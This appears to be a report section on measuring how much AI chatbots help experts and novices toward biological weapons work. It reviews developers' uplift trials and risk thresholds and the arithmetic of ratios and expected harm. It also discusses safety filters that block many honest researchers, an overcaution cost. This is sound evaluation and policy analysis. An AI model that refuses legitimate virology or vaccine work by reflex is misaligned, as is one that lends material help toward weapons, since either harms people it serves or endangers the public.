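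Logs don't show who is an expert, so White and colleagues treated people as experts if they visited certain specialist sites. Palotti, Hanbury and Müller (2014), in *Exploiting Health Related Features to Infer User Expertise in the Medical Domain*, argue that this works badly in medicine. About a third of the people who use PubMed, a database of medical research, are laypeople, and the database matters more to researchers than to practising doctors. Putting people in the wrong group would usually make experts and novices look more alike than they are. Any finding about which sources experts choose is also partly circular, because people were classed as experts by the sites they visited.

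Laboratory studies can test knowledge directly. In *Knowledge in the head and on the web*, Duggan and Payne (2008) had people answer trivia questions about football and music, first from memory and then using the web. People who knew more about a topic were better at searching it, even for answers they didn't already know. They also spent less time on each page, gave up on unpromising lines of inquiry sooner and typed shorter queries.

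*Demographically-Inspired Query Variants Using an LLM* (2025) describes another study, in which experts wrote longer queries than novices and were 50% more likely to use technical vocabulary. Both findings on length could be right, since one player's name may be enough for a football question while a medical question needs several exact terms. Knowing the right words probably matters more than query length.

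Amadieu and Mariné report that people with a background in psychology found more correct answers on a website, in less time, than people without one. The gap widened as the problems became harder. When a problem had no answer on the site, the experts reworded their queries more often than the novices did, because they could think of more psychology terms to try. Duggan and Payne found that experts give up sooner. The two findings can both be true, because someone with several lines of inquiry in mind can drop one quickly and try another.

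Experts also choose better from the same list of results. Kiseleva, Montes García and colleagues (2015), in *The Impact of Technical Domain Expertise on Search Behavior and Task Outcome*, gave 29 people questions about two programming languages. The researchers wrote the queries themselves and shuffled the ten results, so nobody could benefit from better wording or from the search engine's ranking. Everyone favoured results near the top of the page, but people who scored well on a test of the language did so less and chose correct answers more often. Most of the participants were already skilled programmers, so the study provides little evidence about complete beginners.

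### Scent, patches and page time

Foraging theory could explain these differences, although most of the studies were not designed to test it. Experts recognise technical terms that don't help a beginner judge where a link leads. Because wrong clicks lead to more misleading links, even slightly better judgement can make a search much shorter.

Kang, Fu and Kannampallil (2010), in *Exploiting knowledge-in-the-head and knowledge-in-the-social-web*, tested this kind of judgement with a search engine and with a system of tags, which are labels other users attach to pages. The tags helped both experts and novices. But experts were better at interpreting them and thinking of search terms, and they found information more successfully with either system.

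Experts also know which patches exist. In *Domain-specific search strategies for the effective retrieval of healthcare and shopping information*, Bhavnani (2002) watched experts in healthcare and online shopping search inside and outside their own fields. According to Palotti and colleagues, the experts could easily complete tasks in their own field without a search engine because they already knew which website to use. This knowledge removes almost all the effort of moving between patches. It is a form of enrichment that experts build up over years, so a beginner can't match it by searching harder for an afternoon.

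Experts may spend less time on each page because they read technical material faster, as White and colleagues suggested. They may also leave a page sooner because they can reach the next good source quickly, as the marginal value theorem would predict.

### Who should gain more from a chatbot?

Novices usually spend more effort searching than experts, so a chatbot can save them more. Suppose a beginner with a faulty sewing machine needs ten sources and spends six minutes finding each one and six minutes reading it, for a total of two hours. A repairer needs four sources and spends one minute finding each one and four minutes reading it, for a total of 20 minutes. A perfect chatbot could save the beginner almost two hours, but the repairer 20 minutes at most.

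Some evidence from before chatbots suggests that novices benefit from using experts' search methods. For *Strategy hub*, Bhavnani, Bichakjian and colleagues (2006) worked with physicians to identify good procedures for finding information about a disease, then put them on a website. In a controlled experiment, the site seemed to help novices find more complete and accurate information than general search engines or specialist medical sites did. A chatbot can provide similar guidance on almost any subject.

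The case for experts gaining more depends on what happens after the chatbot answers. Suppose a repair succeeds only if the user mentions the detail that matters, and then either the chatbot answers correctly or the user notices the mistake and corrects it. The chance of success is

q × (a + (1 − a) × c)

where q is the chance that the user mentions the detail, a is the chance that the chatbot's answer is right, and c is the chance that the user corrects a wrong answer. Say that the beginner mentions the detail 60% of the time and never corrects a mistake, while the repairer always mentions it and corrects half of the mistakes. The chatbot is right about a routine fault 90% of the time and about an obscure one 40% of the time. The web-only figures below are also invented.

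| Fault and user | Web only | With chatbot | Gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine, beginner | 20% | 54% | 34 |
| Routine, repairer | 90% | 95% | 5 |
| Obscure, beginner | 5% | 24% | 19 |
| Obscure, repairer | 30% | 70% | 40 |

The beginner gains more on the routine fault, where the repairer has little room to improve. On the obscure fault, the repairer gains about twice as many percentage points, but the beginner's success rate rises by a larger factor (4.8 versus 2.3). Who gained more on the obscure fault therefore depends on whether gains are measured as differences or ratios.

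A proper test of the two predictions would have novices and experts do the same tasks, with and without the same model. If novices gain more, the gap between the groups' scores should narrow when both have the model, and novices should save the most time. If experts gain more, the gap should widen, and experts should correct answers that novices accept, which researchers could check in the chat logs. Experts with the model should also do better than the model alone, which the novices in Zhang's study often failed to do.

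OpenAI's 2024 trial came closest to this design. Its experts appeared to gain more than its students, but the experts also used a version of GPT-4 that didn't refuse dangerous questions.

### Trials with trained biologists

Anthropic has run several trials with biologists with doctorates. In the trial for Claude Opus 4.5, participants wrote a detailed protocol for a difficult virology task. Deloitte designed the trial and a rubric with 18 possible critical failures. The system card gives the average score for people using each model and the ratio of that score to the web-only group's. The web-only scores in this table are calculated from those figures.

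| Model | Web only | Web and model | Ratio | Critical failures with model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 31% | 40% | 1.32 | 9.57 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 27% | 50% | 1.82 | 8.36 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 34% | 67% | 1.97 | 5.8 |

The ratio for Opus 4.5 is only slightly higher than for Opus 4, but the gain is 33 percentage points, compared with 22 for Opus 4. The Opus 4.5 trial allowed four days instead of two, which raised the web-only group's score and kept the ratio down.

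Before the trial, Anthropic said it would treat a ratio above 2 as an important sign of increasing capability. Ten people used Opus 4.5 and eleven used only the web. If one of those eleven had scored about six percentage points lower, the ratio would have passed 2, so the difference between 1.97 and 2 means little.

The next published trial, for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, set a similar task and gave participants 16 hours of working time. Six biologists used only the web, ten also used Claude Opus 4.6, and twelve also used Mythos Preview with its safeguards removed. Anthropic reports that the Mythos Preview group did significantly better than the web group. The Mythos Preview group's protocols averaged 4.3 critical failures, compared with 6.6 for the Opus 4.6 group. Nobody in any group produced a complete protocol.

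People using Opus 4.6 did worse on this measure than people using the older Opus 4.5 in the earlier trial, who averaged 5.6 according to the later system card. The earlier group had an extra day to do the work, and both groups were small, so a difference of one or two critical failures between trials may be weak evidence about the models.

This trial had 28 human participants and five AI agents running Mythos Preview without a person, though some accounts describe it as a trial of 33 people. The average scores are also uncertain. Those accounts give 0.64 with the model and 0.37 without, but *Section 2*, an unofficial summary of the system card, gives the control group's average as 0.27. The ratio between the two groups would be about 1.7 if the control average was 0.37 and 2.4 if it was 0.27. The counts of critical failures, which Anthropic states directly, are more reliable.

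The five agents averaged 4.0 critical failures, about the same as the biologists who used the model, and every agent scored at least as well as the median biologist. If trained users add a lot by asking better questions and catching mistakes, the biologists should have done clearly better than the agents. But the agents had more tools, and the biologists had doctorates but no background in weapons or biodefence, so they may not have been experts in this task.

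### What specialists said about the model

Anthropic also asked more than a dozen specialists, including virologists and biosecurity researchers, to work with Mythos Preview and rate its help from 0 to 4. The median rating was 2, which meant the model saved an expert meaningful time and filled gaps in neighbouring fields. Two of the biology specialists gave it a 3, comparable to consulting a knowledgeable colleague, and nobody gave it a 4.

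The specialists said that the model could compress weeks of reading across several fields into one session. This is the most direct published claim about how much search effort a chatbot saves experts, but it is only their impression. Nobody timed the same specialists doing the reading without the model or checked how much of it they would have needed to do.

Several of the specialists independently concluded that the model "helps most where the user knows least". That supports the prediction that novices gain more, and suggests that an expert working outside their own field can benefit much as a novice does. But one specialist pointed out that people find it harder to spot mistakes in subjects they don't know. A model could therefore seem most helpful where its errors are hardest to see.

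The specialists also found that the model tended to develop flawed ideas instead of challenging them, and that it stated guesses as confidently as established facts. Graders also saw the model develop flawed ideas in a separate trial, in which ten biologists with doctorates used it to write plans for a hypothetical biological attack. No plan both relied heavily on the model's help and was likely to succeed. The specialists, by contrast, consistently produced largely feasible scenarios.

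Anthropic takes this as a sign that the model multiplies the abilities people already have. That fits the prediction that experts gain more, but the comparison can't establish it. The ten biologists had no control group, and the specialists might have produced feasible scenarios without any model, so a higher final score doesn't show that the model helped more.

Anthropic's trials of Claude Opus 4 point the other way. Novices' scores rose from 25% to 63% with the model, while those of biologists with doctorates rose from about 27% to 50%, so the novices gained more in both ratio and percentage points. But the two groups did different tasks with different rubrics, and the biologists' task was probably harder, so the comparison is only suggestive.

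Newer models may be more useful to experts. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic judged that the model fell short of the company's threshold for helping people create novel weapons, but said this was much less clear than for earlier models. It thought a version without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced groups. The *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* asks Anthropic to run larger evaluations with human participants and to work with outside organisations on new tests.

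### Should researchers worry more about experts?

Some argue that researchers should concentrate on experts because a trained person needs less help to become dangerous. Someone who already has laboratory skills and access to equipment may lack only a few pieces of knowledge, and could succeed if a chatbot supplied them. A novice with the same chatbot would still fail for other reasons. On this view, a developer that waits for novices to succeed in a trial will be warned too late, because the same model, or an earlier one, may already have been helping experts.

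Two historical cases give this argument some support. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which tried to make biological and chemical weapons, had members with graduate degrees in science, and a senior biodefence researcher was probably behind the 2001 letter attacks in the United States. These cases show that people with scientific training can intend to cause harm, though two cases are too few to show how common such people are.

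The main reply is that novices far outnumber experts. By a rough count, the United States has about 200,000 people with doctorates in biology and a population of 300 million, or about 1,500 people for each biologist. If the same tiny share of each group wanted to cause harm, almost everyone who wanted to would be a novice.

A harmless example shows how both sides can be right at different times. Suppose there are 1,500 amateur cooks for every trained pastry chef, and the same share of each group attempts a very difficult cake. If half of the chefs and one in 10,000 amateurs succeed, then for every chef who tries, there are on average 0.5 successes by chefs and 0.15 by amateurs.

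An early chatbot raises the chefs' success rate to 80% and the amateurs' to one in 5,000. This adds 0.3 successes by chefs and 0.15 by amateurs, so most of the increase comes from chefs. A better chatbot then raises only the amateurs' rate, to one in 1,000. This adds 1.2 successes, and amateurs now produce about two thirds of the total.

The example assumes that experts benefit first, which may not be true of every model. A chatbot limited to textbook material helps beginners but gives specialists nothing new. Anthropic likewise decided that its models could meaningfully help people with basic training while it still doubted that they could replace rare expertise. Uplift may therefore appear first among novices, even if the danger comes first from experts, who start much closer to success.

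The argument also leaves out people between the two extremes, such as science graduates with a little laboratory experience. They far outnumber specialists and need much less help than complete beginners. Studies often group them with one side or the other. Hong and colleagues, for example, counted biology undergraduates as novices.

### The missing laboratory trials

As of early December 2026, no published trial appears to have compared experts' laboratory work with and without a chatbot. The evidence on experts comes from written plans and protocols and from experts' own opinions. This evidence can show whether a model helps someone find and organise information, but not whether it would help an experienced person finish laboratory work sooner or more often.

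Experts are expensive to recruit and differ widely. A researcher three years past a doctorate and a professor with 20 years in the same field may both count as experts, and if the groups are small, most of the stronger people could easily end up in one group by chance. One solution is a crossover trial, in which each person does one task with the model and a similar task without it. Half start with the model and half without, so that practice doesn't favour either condition.

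A crossover trial, which compares people with themselves, can need far fewer participants than a trial with separate groups. If people's scores on the two tasks have a correlation of 0.8, it needs about a tenth as many. The difficulty is finding two tasks that are equally hard but different enough that doing one doesn't teach people how to do the other.

A trial that compares experts with and without a model should record how long they take as well as whether they finish, because most experts may finish a routine task either way. Saving time would matter most in projects that take many rounds of trial and error, because an expert could attempt more rounds.

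### What a misuse report can and can't show

Developers' own monitoring provides some evidence about who uses chatbots for dangerous work. In September 2026, Anthropic said that it had blocked scientists who used its Claude models "in ways that could support biological weapons development", according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*. That these users were described as scientists is a reason to consider experts when deciding whom to study. But "could support" describes possible uses of the work and doesn't establish what the scientists intended.

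Detected cases also don't measure uplift. There is no comparison group, so nobody knows how far the same people would have got with the web, their colleagues and their own training. The help they asked for may have saved them months or only ten minutes.

The cases can't show how common misuse is among experts and novices either, because monitoring may catch one group more often than the other. Suppose 100 strong players and 1,000 beginners cheat on a chess website. The site checks strong players' games closely and catches half of these cheaters, but only 5% of the beginners. It catches 50 people from each group, although ten times as many beginners cheated. Chatbot monitoring could be biased in either direction, because an expert's precise technical questions may be easier to flag than a novice's vague ones, or easier to pass off as ordinary research.

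## How large a saving should count as material?

Uplift is material if it is large enough to change a decision about releasing, restricting or regulating a model. Developers have to make these decisions even when trials are inconclusive and monitoring catches an unknown share of misuse. OpenAI and Anthropic have each published standards that describe whom a model must not help and with what tasks, but neither company gives a figure for how much help is too much.

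### The standards now in force

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is the company's policy on AI capabilities that could cause severe harm. OpenAI rates a model "High" for biology and chemistry if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables them to create known threats. A novice is anyone with a basic technical background in a relevant subject. "Counterfactual" means beyond what novices could have done with unlimited use of the tools available in 2021, before chatbots became popular. OpenAI requires strong safeguards before it releases a High model.

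The next level is "Critical". A model reaches it by enabling an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or by completing the whole process without human help when connected to the right equipment. OpenAI says it would then halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards.

OpenAI's rules consider cost only when deciding which dangers to track. A danger qualifies if it couldn't have been brought about with existing tools at the same scale, by the same kind of person or "for that cost". A large enough reduction in search effort could therefore count in principle. But the High threshold depends on what novices can create, so a model that only saved time for people who would have succeeded anyway would probably not meet it.

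The 2021 baseline stays fixed as models improve, so a large total gain is visible even when each step is small. When choosing safeguards, however, OpenAI may relax its own requirements if another developer releases an equally capable model without comparable protection. It must first confirm the facts and judge that the change won't meaningfully raise the overall risk, and it must also announce the change and remain more protective than the other developer.

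These rules may soon change. OpenAI said in August 2026 that the framework no longer fitted the systems it was building (Constantin, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, 2026). No replacement appears to have come out by early December, and OpenAI was still using the same ratings in November. It gave both GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol a High rating for biology and chemistry (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier*, 2026).

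The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July has separate thresholds for known and novel weapons. A model crosses the threshold for known weapons if it can "significantly help" people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain, and then use, a weapon that could do catastrophic damage. Anthropic doesn't specify a baseline for this threshold or define "significantly".

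Anthropic is more specific about novel weapons. It asks whether a model could let a well-resourced team do work that would require one of the world's few hundred leading specialists if only the best AI models of 2023 were available. The team might have millions of dollars and people with recent doctorates from top programmes. The weapon would have to be capable of harm at least comparable to that of COVID-19. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists a change to this threshold since the previous report.

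| Threshold | Baseline | Who gets the help | How much help |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Tools available in 2021 | People with a basic relevant technical background | "Meaningful" help that enables them to create known threats |
| OpenAI, Critical | None named | Experts, or nobody if the model works alone | Enough to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or to do all the work |
| Anthropic, known weapons | None named | People with a basic technical background | "Significantly help" |
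| Anthropic, novel weapons | Best AI models of 2023 | Well-resourced teams | Enough to replace a rare specialist |

Developers also have legal obligations. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company complies with California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. When it published the document in May, OpenAI (2026) said the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach.

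For legal purposes, OpenAI's definition of severe risk includes the risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of losses in a single incident. In the Preparedness Framework, severe harm means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Helping someone cause a disaster that killed 100 people would therefore meet the first threshold but not the second. Both thresholds describe the size of the harm and don't set a minimum for uplift.

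The governance framework gives examples of what OpenAI considers minor, such as identifying relevant literature and bringing together public information within a field. These belong to its lowest tier for weapons risks, which covers models with "minimal advantage" over search engines. The middle tier has the same definition as High. Its examples include information that a non-specialist would struggle to find on the open internet or in manuals, comparable to what they would learn by talking directly with an expert.

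OpenAI doesn't use foraging terms, but in those terms a model that only makes sources quicker to reach would belong in its lowest tier. The model would move up if it supplied information that a novice probably wouldn't have found or understood. The lowest tier also includes models that give experts minor uplift or lower barriers. Anyone who thinks experts are the main danger will find that hard to accept, because a modest saving may matter most to someone who needs little help.

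### Numerical lines that developers have tried

In its 2024 trial of GPT-4, OpenAI used an accuracy score of 8 out of 10 as its threshold for increased concern. Only a 10 meant that an answer would work, but OpenAI reasoned that answers close to 10 were also worrying. It then compared how many people in each group scored at least 8.

Counting the people who reach a threshold score can give a very different result from averaging everyone's scores. Suppose novices are designing a wooden kayak and the threshold is 8. If a chatbot raises every score from 3 to 5, the average rises by two points, but nobody reaches the threshold. If it instead raises half of the scores from 7 to 8 and leaves the rest unchanged, the average rises by only half a point, but half the group reaches the threshold.

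OpenAI also tried other cut-offs. Experts with GPT-4 met cut-offs of 7 and 8 more often than experts without it. The effect on their combined results was moderately large but not statistically significant. Cut-offs of 9 and 10 were not very informative, because very few people scored that high on any task but one.

OpenAI acknowledged that it didn't know what level of access to information would be dangerous. It also expected that level to change as technology for turning online information into physical results became easier to get. A score of 8 could therefore become more worrying over time even if the model and its users stayed the same.

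Anthropic used ratios in its 2025 system cards. It associated a fivefold uplift in novices' plans with significant additional risk. For protocols written by biologists with doctorates, it treated a ratio above 2 as an important sign of increasing capability. The first figure concerns the danger from novices and the second concerns how fast models are becoming useful to trained people, so they aren't interchangeable.

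Both are ratios of scores, and a score isn't a chance of success. If kayak designs score 15% with the web and 75% with a chatbot, the uplift is fivefold. But if every design still has a leak, just as every plan in Anthropic's novice trials had a critical failure, the chatbot hasn't produced any more kayaks that float. If the chatbot instead raises designs from 80% to 100% by finding the last leak, the uplift is only 1.25-fold, even though all the kayaks now float.

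### Why hours saved don't settle the matter

A large saving in search time can make little difference to a whole project. Suppose the kayak takes 100 hours, with 20 spent finding, reading and checking information and 80 spent building. A chatbot that cuts the search time by 90% saves 18 hours, so the project takes 82 hours and goes 1.22 times as fast.

In general, let s be the share of total effort spent searching and r the fraction of the searching that the chatbot removes. The effort that remains is 1 − sr of the original, so the speed-up is

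1 / (1 − sr)

With r = 0.9 and s = 0.2, the formula gives the 1.22 above. If searching takes 80 of the 100 hours instead, s is 0.8 and the same chatbot makes the project about 3.6 times as fast. Engineers call this formula Amdahl's law and use it to calculate how much a computer speeds up when one of its parts gets faster.

A perfect chatbot, one that eliminated all search effort (r = 1), would speed up the project by a factor of 1/(1 − s), where s is the share of effort spent searching. That factor is 1.25 when searching takes a fifth of the effort. However good chatbots become at finding and explaining information, that alone can't make a project five times as fast unless searching takes at least four fifths of the effort.

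The figure for r must subtract any new work the chatbot creates, such as wording questions and checking answers. If that work takes longer than the chatbot saves, r is negative and the project slows down. Some of the remaining time may also be spent waiting, for example for glue to dry, which a chatbot doesn't shorten.

No trial has measured s or r for hazardous work, and knowing the total time saved isn't enough to work them out. In the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, models cut the average time on the cell culture task by about 15%. That equals about three quarters of the search time if searching took up a fifth of the web group's time, but only about a fifth of the search time if it took up four fifths. Both calculations assume that the models helped only with searching, although some of the saving probably came from fewer failed attempts.

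### When saved time keeps people going

The formula also assumes that the person would finish even without the chatbot. Many people give up, so a modest saving in hours can greatly increase how many succeed.

Suppose that one in 20 of the remaining kayak builders gives up in each hour of searching. About 36% finish a 20-hour search (0.95^20). If a chatbot cuts the search to two hours, about 90% finish it (0.95^2). The project is only 1.22 times as fast, but 2.5 times as many people get through the search. If a chatbot cuts an 80-hour search to eight hours, the share who finish it rises from 1.7% to 66%, or about 40 times as many people.

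The result depends heavily on how patient people are. If only one in 200 gives up each hour, about 90% finish the 20-hour search without the chatbot and 99% finish with it. Someone who would never give up saves 18 hours but is no more likely to finish.

The dropout rate in a trial is a poor guide to how long a would-be attacker would persist. Participants are usually paid and follow a fixed schedule, which may keep them going longer than they would on their own. A person with a strong motive, however, might persist longer than any paid volunteer. A developer that wants to account for attackers giving up therefore has to make an assumption about how long they would persist.

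### Ratios, percentage points and the number of people

Suppose a chatbot raises the success rate from 1% to 2% on one task and from 30% to 45% on another. The first increase is larger as a ratio (2 versus 1.5), but the second is much larger in percentage points (15 versus 1). A developer that restricts any model with a ratio of 2 or more would act only on the first result, while one that acts on a rise of 10 points would act only on the second.

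If 1,000 people attempt each task, the chatbot adds 10 successes on the first and 150 on the second. But a very hard task may attract more people than an easier one. If 100,000 people attempt the first and only 100 attempt the second, the chatbot adds 1,000 successes on the first and 15 on the second. Percentage points are therefore the better measure of successes added per attempt, but calculating the total also requires the number of attempts.

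The severity of the outcome matters too. Suppose people who follow a chatbot's plumbing advice go from a 30% to a 45% chance of a small leak that costs $20 to clean up. The average cost rises by $3 per job. If their chance of a flood that costs $30,000 goes from 1% to 2%, the average cost rises by $300 per job, a hundred times as much.

The three factors combine into a simple formula. If N people attempt something, their chance of success goes from p₀ to p₁, and each success does harm H, then the expected extra harm is

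N × (p₁ − p₀) × H

This treats N as fixed, but more people may try a project if a chatbot makes it look easier. If 1,000 people start building kayaks and 1% succeed, there are 10 kayaks. If a chatbot attracts another 500 people and doubles the success rate, there are 30. A trial would measure only the change in success rate, because the researchers decide how many people take part. Its results would therefore suggest 10 extra kayaks instead of 20.

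Increases in low success rates are also very hard to detect. A trial would need about 160 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 30% to 45%, and about 2,300 in each group for a rise from 1% to 2%. When the harm is extreme, the increases that matter most may be too small for any affordable trial to detect.

### A fixed ratio

A fixed ratio is attractive mainly because a developer can announce it in advance. Outsiders can then see whether a model crossed it, and the developer can't easily change it after an inconvenient result.

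A ratio also has a sensible connection to harm, provided that the number of attempts and the harm per success don't change. If the expected harm from existing tools is B per year, a model that multiplies successes by u adds (u − 1) × B. If society will accept no more than A in extra harm, the highest acceptable ratio is

u = 1 + A/B

Suppose amateur plumbers cause $1 million of flooding a year in one town, and the town will tolerate another $500,000. The limit is then 1.5 times the current damage. If they cause only $100,000 of flooding, the limit is 6 times. The right ratio depends on how much harm people already cause and how much more is acceptable, so it could fall anywhere in that range or well outside it.

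That makes a universal figure such as 5 hard to defend without stating A and B. For mass-casualty weapons, past cases are so rare that estimates of B could easily be wrong by a factor of ten or more. Published trials have also shown practical weaknesses in ratios. A ratio changes with the grading rubric, can't go very high when the control group does well, and can cross the threshold because of one or two people when the groups are small.

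A fixed ratio seems most useful for deciding when a developer should investigate further, which is when a model exceeds it on an unchanged test. A result below the ratio is only weak evidence that the model is safe.

### A change in who can succeed

The thresholds that OpenAI and Anthropic use depend mostly on whether a model lets a novice do what previously took training, or lets a trained team work without a rare specialist. This usefully focuses on cases where the number of capable people could increase sharply. It also excludes savings that are convenient but don't change who succeeds.

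"Novices can do it" could describe almost any success rate. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical commentary on the 2025 version, objects that the High threshold could mean enabling 0.01% of novices or 100% of them. Among a million people with a basic technical background, that range runs from 100 people to all of them. Anthropic's phrase "significantly help" is open to the same objection.

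OpenAI or Anthropic could remove much of the ambiguity by naming the share of people a model would have to enable and a time limit, such as one in 100 within a year. The cutoff would still be awkward, because a model that enabled 0.9% of people would be almost as dangerous as one that enabled 1.1%, but researchers would know what a trial had to show.

The definition of a novice also affects which trials are relevant. Both companies mean someone with a basic technical background. Hong and colleagues' participants, many of them biology undergraduates, are a reasonable match. Most of the ten people who answered the shorter questions in Zhang and colleagues' study had backgrounds in subjects such as English and film. Their large gains show that a model can help complete beginners with hard questions, but they don't directly test either company's threshold.

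Any standard of this kind also needs to limit outside help and specify how much time a novice has. If a novice succeeds with a chatbot, a fully equipped laboratory and a patient supervisor, that doesn't show that novices can succeed with a chatbot alone. Failure after a week also doesn't rule out success in six months.

### Expected harm

Adding up expected harm avoids the choice between ratios and percentage points because it combines the number of attempts, the change in the chance of success and the severity of each success. The total can also be compared with benefits. Anthropic's current policy moves in this direction by requiring regular reports on whether the benefits of its models justify the risks of training and releasing them. Anthropic also recommends that all developers make a strong argument that their models won't make small groups significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe.

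Errors in the calculation's inputs multiply. If estimates of the number of attempts and the harm per success could each be ten times too low, and the estimate of uplift five times too low, the true figure could be 500 times the calculated one. A developer under commercial pressure could choose a favourable value for each input without writing anything obviously false.

Another question is whose contribution to count. Anthropic's earlier policy committed it to reducing the risk from its own models to an acceptable level, whatever its competitors did. Its current policy separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it can't commit to following if other developers don't. It argues that if a careful developer pauses, less careful ones may set the pace, which could leave the world less safe.

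That argument is coherent, but every developer can use it, and the same problem arises with shifting baselines. Expected harm across the whole industry is a better basis for regulation, because a regulator can restrict all developers at once.

Even a rough calculation can show which assumption matters most. If raising the number of attempts from ten to a hundred changes the result from acceptable to unacceptable, better evidence about intentions would be more valuable than another trial. If the result depends instead on the novice success rate, the trial would be worth paying for.

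### When nobody can show that a model is safe

Developers often have to decide whether a model crosses a risk threshold before they have good evidence. One approach is to treat the model as crossing it unless they can rule that out. OpenAI says it has done this even without direct evidence that a model had crossed the threshold. Anthropic did the same with Claude Opus 4.

The case for this depends on the relative costs of the two possible mistakes. Let C be the cost of restricting a safe model, M the cost of failing to restrict a dangerous one, and p the probability that the model is dangerous. Restricting has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C, and not restricting has an expected cost of p × M. Restricting is therefore the better choice when

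p > C / (C + M)

If missing a danger is 99 times as bad as raising a false alarm, the developer should restrict the model once the probability of danger exceeds 1%. This reasoning underlies OpenAI's view that, in tests of model risk, missing a danger could be much worse than raising a false alarm.

OpenAI's assessment of o1-preview, a model it released in September 2024, shows how hard it can be to rule out uplift. OpenAI concluded that the model could help experts plan how to create a known threat, so it raised the model's risk rating from "low" to "medium". It also concluded that the model couldn't meaningfully help novices, because they would need hands-on laboratory skills that models couldn't replace. If it had found that novices could benefit meaningfully, its rules at the time would have required extra safeguards before release.

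A post published the following month on the blog Planned Obsolescence argues that OpenAI's tests didn't clearly establish this. OpenAI was still developing a laboratory test, so it relied on three multiple-choice tests. According to the post, such tests could support the conclusion only if they were clearly easier than helping a novice and the model clearly failed them.

| Test | o1-preview | Experts |
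|---|---|---|
| ProtocolQA | 81% | About 79% |
| Tacit Knowledge and Troubleshooting | 69% (near-final version) | Not reported |
| Cloning Scenarios | 39% (near-final version) | 60% |

ProtocolQA tests whether people can find mistakes in laboratory instructions. The final version of o1-preview did about as well on it as experts who could search the web. OpenAI gave no human score for the test of tacit knowledge, but an expert wouldn't necessarily have scored much higher than 69%, because hard multiple-choice tests often include faulty questions. In one well-known benchmark, only 43% of the virology questions were free of errors.

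The model did clearly worse than experts on Cloning Scenarios, a test of planning multi-step work with DNA. But that test was meant for professional research and may be harder than anything a novice would need. The experts also had specialised software and could break each problem into parts, while the model had to answer in one go. The lack of software may not explain the gap, though, since o1-preview and other models did not clearly improve on this test when the US AI Safety Institute gave them some tools, including DNA software.

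The post adds that a model's score alone may understate what a novice could do with it. On an earlier test with longer answers, novices scored 20% to 30% with the web and 50% to 70% with GPT-4o. OpenAI later reported that GPT-4o alone scored about 0%. The questions or the marking may have changed between the two reports, so the size of the gap between GPT-4o alone and novices using it is uncertain.

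The critique convincingly shows that OpenAI hadn't ruled out meaningful help, though the post doesn't claim that o1-preview provided it. OpenAI's conclusion may well have been right, since stronger models from mid-2025 produced no clear increase in novices' success on the main laboratory tasks, and the trial's upper bound made a very large effect unlikely. But OpenAI didn't have those results when it had to decide.

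The same test results can lead to different release decisions depending on who has the burden of proof. Three multiple-choice tests are nowhere near enough to show that a model is either dangerous or safe, so they couldn't justify stopping a release if critics had to prove danger, or allowing one if the developer had to prove safety. OpenAI now recognises part of this problem in its governance framework, saying that some evaluations can help rule out a dangerous capability but that passing them doesn't prove a model has it.

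### What caution costs researchers

C is not close to zero, which makes precaution harder to choose. Legitimate researchers also use chatbots to find papers, understand unfamiliar methods and work out why an experiment failed. A filter that sends a would-be attacker back to the web does the same to these researchers, who then have to do whatever searching the model would have saved them.

Because harmful requests are rare, most of the people a filter blocks are likely to be honest. Suppose a bank screens a million card payments, of which 100 are fraudulent. A filter that stops 95% of the frauds and 1% of the honest payments will block 95 frauds and about 10,000 honest payments. The bank may still find this worthwhile if each fraud costs enough, but it should count the inconvenience to all 10,000 customers.

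Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that in August 2026 Anthropic cut blocks from the model's biology filters by about 85% to reduce false alarms. A change that large suggests that the earlier filters considerably hindered ordinary work. It doesn't show that introducing them was a mistake, because a developer unsure of the risk may reasonably start with a broad filter and narrow it as it learns more.

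The 85% figure doesn't measure the extra risk either. If almost all the blocks that Anthropic removed were on harmless questions, researchers gained a lot and attackers gained little, but the trade was less favourable if many were on borderline questions. Finding out would require sampling the requests and judging each one.

Developers can further reduce the downsides of caution by giving some people more access than others. Anthropic's policy allows exemptions from its filters for trusted users, and OpenAI lists restricting access to trusted people as a possible safeguard. Verifying users takes time and may exclude students, small laboratories and researchers in countries where institutions are harder to verify. But it lets a developer treat a saving as material for the general public while still offering it to some researchers.

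This matters most in the fields that Anthropic still restricts. According to Constantin, these include virology and toxicology, where the same work can help prevent harm or cause it. People who develop vaccines or antidotes are therefore among those an overly strict filter would hurt most, and the calculation should include their lost time as well as the harm the filter prevents.
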